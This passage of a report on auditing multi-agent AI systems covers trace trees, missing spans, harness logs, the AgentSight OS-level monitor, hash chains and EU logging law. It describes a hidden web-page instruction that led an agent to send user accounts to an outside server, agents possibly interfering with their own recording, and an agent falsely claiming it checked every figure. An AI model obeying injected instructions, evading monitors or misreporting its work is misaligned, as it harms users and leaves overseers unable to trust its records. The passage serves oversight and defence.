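South and colleagues warn about this kind of hasty approval. Their main safeguard is to limit which resources an agent can reach, because those limits hold even if someone tricks the model. The three tokens cover the step from the user to an agent. If one agent then passes on part of its permission, as when the Coordinator delegates to the Writer, that step would still need something like a chain of actors.

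Detailed tokens also reduce privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline doesn't need to know all of this. If the agents' tokens carried the user's identity and purpose from service to service, several companies could combine their records and learn far more than from ordinary browsing. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that let the holder reveal only the parts a service needs. A service can then confirm that an agent has permission without necessarily learning who gave it, so an investigator with a good reason to know would need another way to find out.

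### The state of the standards

RFC 8693 has been an internet standards document since 2020, but the rules for agents are still at an early stage. Its publisher, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), has a working group called WIMSE on the identity of running programs. In 2026 the group adopted a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and continued it under a new name. The draft describes how to apply OAuth and other existing standards to agents and where those standards fall short. It doesn't define a new protocol.

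Other proposals have not got as far. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed a way for agents to act on behalf of users, but the draft expired in February 2026. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions, including one for permissions that pass through more than one agent. The OAuth working group can discuss a proposal without accepting it (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*).

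It is not settled whether an agent's identity refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. According to Flanagan, members of the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed this distinction at an IETF meeting in San Francisco. If Search-1 and Search-2 are copies of the same agent and the tokens identify only the software, an investigator can't tell from the tokens which copy used a permission.

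The IETF is also considering a separate effort to record what agents do under delegated authority. It declined a first request for a meeting on the subject in July, made in Kühlewind (2026), *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, but held a session at the San Francisco meeting. The agenda set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter of a possible working group. A related draft, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), aims for a record from which an investigator could reconstruct the whole chain from the user's intention to the action, including each delegation.

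NIST, the US government's standards agency, published ten principles on 27 October 2026 in a post titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it, and its permissions should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

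NIST plans to demonstrate the principles with companies and then publish a practical guide. It was still collecting comments for the project in late 2026. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, said standards are normally "much more mature" before such a project begins. NIST received about 650 responses to its first paper. Most who commented on standards wanted to adapt the existing ones, while a smaller group wanted to start afresh.

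## Can an auditor rely on the recorded tree?

An auditor can usually take a recorded tree as evidence that the agents in it ran. It is weaker evidence that no other agents took part, or that the tree shows correctly which agent invoked which. Spans go missing through ordinary faults, and the program that runs the agents often keeps the only record of them.

### The Researcher's branch as a separate run

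Suppose that the Coordinator's program puts the Researcher's task in a queue and a second program collects it. If the queue carries the task but not the trace context, the second program opens a new trace with an empty parent field. The database then contains two trees:

```
trace A                      trace B
Coordinator                  Researcher
└── Writer                   ├── Search-1
    └── Reviewer             └── Search-2   (returned the old figure)
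```

An investigator who starts from the published report opens trace A and can follow the old sales figure back to the result of one of the Coordinator's tool calls, but finds no agent below that call and no web page. The cost reported for trace A also does not include three of the agents.

Trace B looks like a normal run, because the first span of a real run also has an empty parent field. The fault is visible in trace A, where a call to start_agent has no agent below it. If the software stored the text of the call, the investigator can search for a trace that begins with the same task message. A shared conversation identifier would also connect the two traces, if both programs recorded it.

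An orphan span, whose parent field points to a span that isn't in the database, is easier to notice. Other faults have signs of their own:

| Fault | Effect on the tree | Possible sign |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Context lost at a queue or between programs | a branch looks like a separate run | a call that should start an agent has no agent below it |
| Sampling | the run is absent or has holes | another system's log contains actions that no trace does |
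| Crash before export | the last spans are missing | orphan spans |
| Tool without instrumentation | everything the tool started is missing | files changed, or the model provider charged for calls, with no matching span |
| Agents that share a name | several agents look like one | spans with the same name overlap in time |
| Information passed through a file or memory | two agents seem unconnected | an agent states a fact that is in none of its recorded inputs |

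These signs are reasons to look further, and some have innocent explanations. For example, an agent may state a fact that its model learned in training.

Sampling means keeping only some of the traces, usually to save storage. If the first program decides for the whole run and passes its decision along with the trace context, the database has either the whole run or nothing. If three programs each keep one run in ten and decide independently, only one run in a thousand will be complete. Sampling works well for measuring average delays but poorly for audits, because a single run in which an agent did something harmful will probably be discarded.

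A crash tends to remove the spans that matter most. Programs often send closed spans in batches, so a crash can lose the batch waiting to be sent as well as every span still open. The agent running at the time may be missing from the record, while the spans of its subagents on other machines remain as orphans.

### Who wrote the record?

Suppose the Writer reports in its last message that it checked every figure. This report may be wrong. The tool calls in the trace are better evidence, because the program that runs the agent records them, not the model. If the Writer made no searches, its report is doubtful. As evidence of publishing, the publishing service's own log is better still, because it doesn't depend on the agents or the program that runs them.

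*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the harness, the program that runs an agent. Thirteen kept no such records, and the other three kept only a log that the harness itself wrote. A language model judged the source code, and a model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts.

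Such records can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a programming agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent refused the reply and stored neither the reply nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, its records lacked tool calls that the model had made. The refused calls started nothing, so an agent tree would still have been correct, but the records would have misled an auditor about what the model had tried to do. Across all five harnesses in the experiment, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

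Even careful readers miss many altered records. Dai and colleagues removed, changed or added one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority among three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

Checking the harness's record against a second one worked much better. The agents ran in a sandbox (a closed test environment) that kept its own ledger of model traffic and processes outside the harness. Fixed rules then compared the two records, treating entries found only in the ledger as omissions by the harness and entries found only in the harness's record as fabrications. In runs with GPT-5.5, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

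The experiment used programming agents on fourteen tasks and didn't test whether a ledger can recover an agent tree. A ledger could probably recover part of one. Every agent has to call a model, so a full list of model calls would reveal any agent that the trace had missed. The list wouldn't show which agent invoked it, but an auditor could look for the task message, which should appear first in the invoker's output and then in the new agent's input. This would reconnect the Researcher to the Coordinator without a parent identifier. The method requires the text of the calls and becomes unreliable if two agents send the same message.

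An auditor who has a model read the records should also check the evidence for the model's conclusions. Dai and colleagues asked three models to quote their evidence and mark which quotations were supported by more than the agent's own words. The models marked 87% to 96% of the quotations, but only 41% to 69% had such support.

### Recording from the operating system

A company can also make a second record on the machine where its agents run. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) observes agents through the operating system, which every program needs to start other programs, open files or connect to a network. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the core of the operating system. Developers don't have to change the agent's code.

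AgentSight collects two streams of events. One contains the prompts and responses that pass between the agent and its model. They are encrypted on the network, so AgentSight reads them on the agent's machine, at the functions that encrypt and decrypt them. The other stream contains system activity, such as new processes (running programs), opened files and network connections. AgentSight links the two in three ways:

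- **Process lineage:** it records which process started which, so it can follow an agent's command through any further programs that the command starts.
- **Time:** it looks for activity within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response.
- **Matching text:** it looks for file names, web addresses or commands from the response in the system activity that follows.

Suppose the Writer's model requests a command that saves draft.md. AgentSight captures the response, then a new process descended from the agent's, and then the opening of draft.md. All three links connect the request to the file operation, so the request very likely caused it. A second language model can then read the linked events and look for suspicious behaviour.

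Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed down Claude Code, with three runs of each task under each condition:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Extra time |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%. With so few runs, the third-of-a-second difference in compile time could be chance, but the overhead seems small.

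In one test, a web page contained hidden instructions to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence from the agent fetching the page to sending the file, and reduced 521 events to 37. The second model detected that the actions didn't fit the task. In another test, six Claude Code subagents worked on the same software, and the record showed some of them waiting for files that others had locked, a kind of dependence that an agent tree would not show.

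However, the tree shows processes rather than agents. If the Researcher and both searches run inside one program, they share a process, and process lineage can't separate them. Two parallel agents may also receive responses within the same half second and request similar commands, which would make it hard to tell which agent caused which command. Zheng and colleagues write that their signals establish causes "definitively", but this claim is too strong because they don't report how many links were correct or incorrect.

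The manual for the current version, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, describes several limitations. Live recording through eBPF needs Linux and administrator rights. Some agents, including Claude Code, contain their own copy of the encryption software, which AgentSight has to find inside the program. It can't capture Cursor's model traffic this way, so it reads the session files that Cursor saves, and the auditor must again rely on a record that the agent's own software wrote. AgentSight also monitors only the machine it runs on, so a subagent on another company's server would appear only as a network connection.

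An agent with enough control over a machine might also interfere with recording on it, deliberately or by accident. It is safer to send each event to another machine as soon as possible, to an account that the agents can't use.

### What a hash chain proves

Many audit products promise tamper-evident logs, in which any later change leaves a visible mark. A common design is a hash chain. In the version in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), a program calculates each entry's hash from the event and the previous entry's hash. The first entry uses the word GENESIS, because nothing comes before it. With short, invented hashes, part of the sales run might look like this:

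| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 1 | Coordinator invoked Researcher | GENESIS | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Researcher invoked Search-2 | 3fa1 | b70c |
| 3 | Coordinator invoked Writer | b70c | 58de |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "Coordinator invoked Search-2". An auditor who recalculates the entry's hash gets a value, perhaps 91e4, that matches neither the stored hash nor the one in entry 3. This tells the auditor that the chain is broken at entry 2.

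A person who controls the whole log can avoid this by recalculating every hash from entry 2 onwards. They can also delete entry 3, because the first two entries alone form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs, therefore has the auditor get the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source. If another company stored "3 entries, 58de" at the end of the run, neither method would work.

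But no chain can reveal an event that the program never recorded or recorded incorrectly. If a bug had recorded Search-1 as the invoker of Search-2, the chain would preserve the mistake. Dai and colleagues tested this by altering aider, a programming agent, to leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. Its hash chain passed the check in all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which also stores proof of its log on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal.

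### When a claim is supported, contradicted or undecidable

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works out what an auditor can conclude from incomplete records. A claim such as "a person approves every report" is too vague to check. Before reading any records, the auditor and the company have to agree on the exact policy, the actions and period the claim covers, which records would decide it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

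Suppose that the company claims that a person approved every report its agents published in March, and that it offers only its own log. The log is signed, and every publication in it has an approval. Zhao's argument shows why this isn't enough:

1. Imagine a second version of March, identical except that an agent also published one report without approval and the log left it out.
2. The log is the same in both versions, and its signatures and hash chain are valid in both.
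3. The claim is true in one version and false in the other.
4. A rule that reads only this log must give the same verdict in both, so it can't reliably declare the claim supported.

To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that covers every publication and is outside the control of the company's agents and the team running them. The publishing service's log might be enough. Contradicting the claim is easier, because it takes only one confirmed publication that has no approval in a complete list of approvals. In all other cases the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record that would have settled the question.

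In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log contains three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log didn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. An auditor can't determine whether the agent sent the fourth email until another record shows who did.

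Zhao hasn't tested the method on real runs and leaves chains of delegation between agents to future work, but the same reasoning applies to an agent tree. A model provider's record of a call from a seventh agent would be enough to contradict the claim that six agents took part in the sales run. To support that claim, the auditor would need records from every provider whose models the agents could have called.

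### Recording the structure or the content

Prompts and tool results are the most useful records for an auditor but also the most dangerous to keep, because they can contain customers' names, medical details, business plans and passwords. An operator can reduce the risk by storing only the structure of a run, meaning its spans, names, times and parent identifiers.

| Question | Structure only | Structure and content |
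| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Which agent invoked Search-2? | yes | yes |
| Did the Researcher ask for current figures? | no | yes |
| Where did the old sales figure come from? | no, though the times narrow it down | usually |
| Did the Reviewer publish something? | yes | yes, and what it published |

By default, Claude Code leaves the content out and Sentry includes it. Cloudflare's wrapper for the AI SDK, a library for building AI programs, leaves it out unless the developer asks for it. AgentSight captures prompts, responses, file paths and the headers of web requests, which often contain access tokens, and its makers advise users to treat all of its databases as sensitive. An auditor therefore has to find out which settings were in force during the run.

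The structure of a trace can also reveal private information, even when the trace contains none of the conversation's text. Someone who sees a span named "search medical records" under a user's conversation identifier can infer that the conversation involved medical records. Cloudflare tells developers not to put user input, credentials or other secrets in the extra fields that identify a trace.

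Some designs keep the content for a limited time. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission service for agents that erases the encrypted text of old entries but keeps a hash of it. The hash chain covers only the hash, so it stays valid after the erasure. If another party still has the text, an auditor can check it against the hash. Erasure protects long documents better than short ones, because someone could recover an erased phone number by hashing every possible number. *Agent Flight Recorder* instead encrypts the content by default and lets the operator disclose individual events.

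### Proposals from 2024

The conflict between oversight and privacy was already clear when *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed three ways for the public and regulators to learn more about how people use agents.

| Proposal | What it involves | Situation in late 2026 |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Agent identifiers | a mark on an agent's requests and other outputs, possibly with details of its user, developer and permissions | OpenTelemetry has fields for an agent's name and identifier; IETF and NIST work on agent identity is unfinished |
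| Real-time monitoring | software that flags or stops problematic behaviour as it happens | several products show running subagents and let users stop them |
| Activity logs | records of an agent's inputs and outputs, kept by the company that runs it and by the tools it uses | tracing products are common; EU logging duties don't apply yet |

Chan and colleagues saw subagents as a particular problem and wrote that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created one. They suggested that an agent's identifier could include whether a user or another agent had deployed it, which is close to a parent identifier. Monitoring software could also raise an alarm when an agent ran a large number of subagents. Current tools can record each new subagent only if the program that starts it is instrumented.

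The paper also describes how such records could enable surveillance and concentrate power. If agents do much of a person's work, a record of the agents is almost a record of the person. The company that runs the agents sees everything they receive and produce, so watching agents may be easier than watching people, and governments or companies could abuse that access. If society came to depend on agents, the companies that provide them would already have a great deal of power, and control over the records could add to it.

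To limit the harm, Chan and colleagues suggested collecting more data only where the risk is higher, and giving each investigator only the detail and records the task requires. Users or their representatives could also decide how others use the data. The paper presents all of these measures as options for further study.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Agents that screen job applicants would probably qualify, but agents that write a sales report would be very unlikely to.

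The law reproduced on the European Commission's page *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

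The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Cloudflare keeps traces for three days on its free plan and seven on its paid plan, so a company that relied on them to meet this duty would have to export them.

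Neither duty applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include hiring.
- 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, which lists existing EU product laws.

A system already on the market by its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

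Neither article mentions parent-child relations between agents. Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and a regulator could argue that a multi-agent system can't reach that level without an agent tree, but a company could argue that a flat log is enough. Zhao makes the broader point that Article 12 requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

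Technical standards may become more specific. According to Zhao, an international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final-draft stage by September 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The IETF's draft on agent authentication, now called AIMS, requires audit records to be tamper-evident and lists seven fields that they must contain at minimum. As a draft, it creates no legal duty. The fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A record with only these fields could show that the Reviewer had asked to publish something, but not what it published or where.
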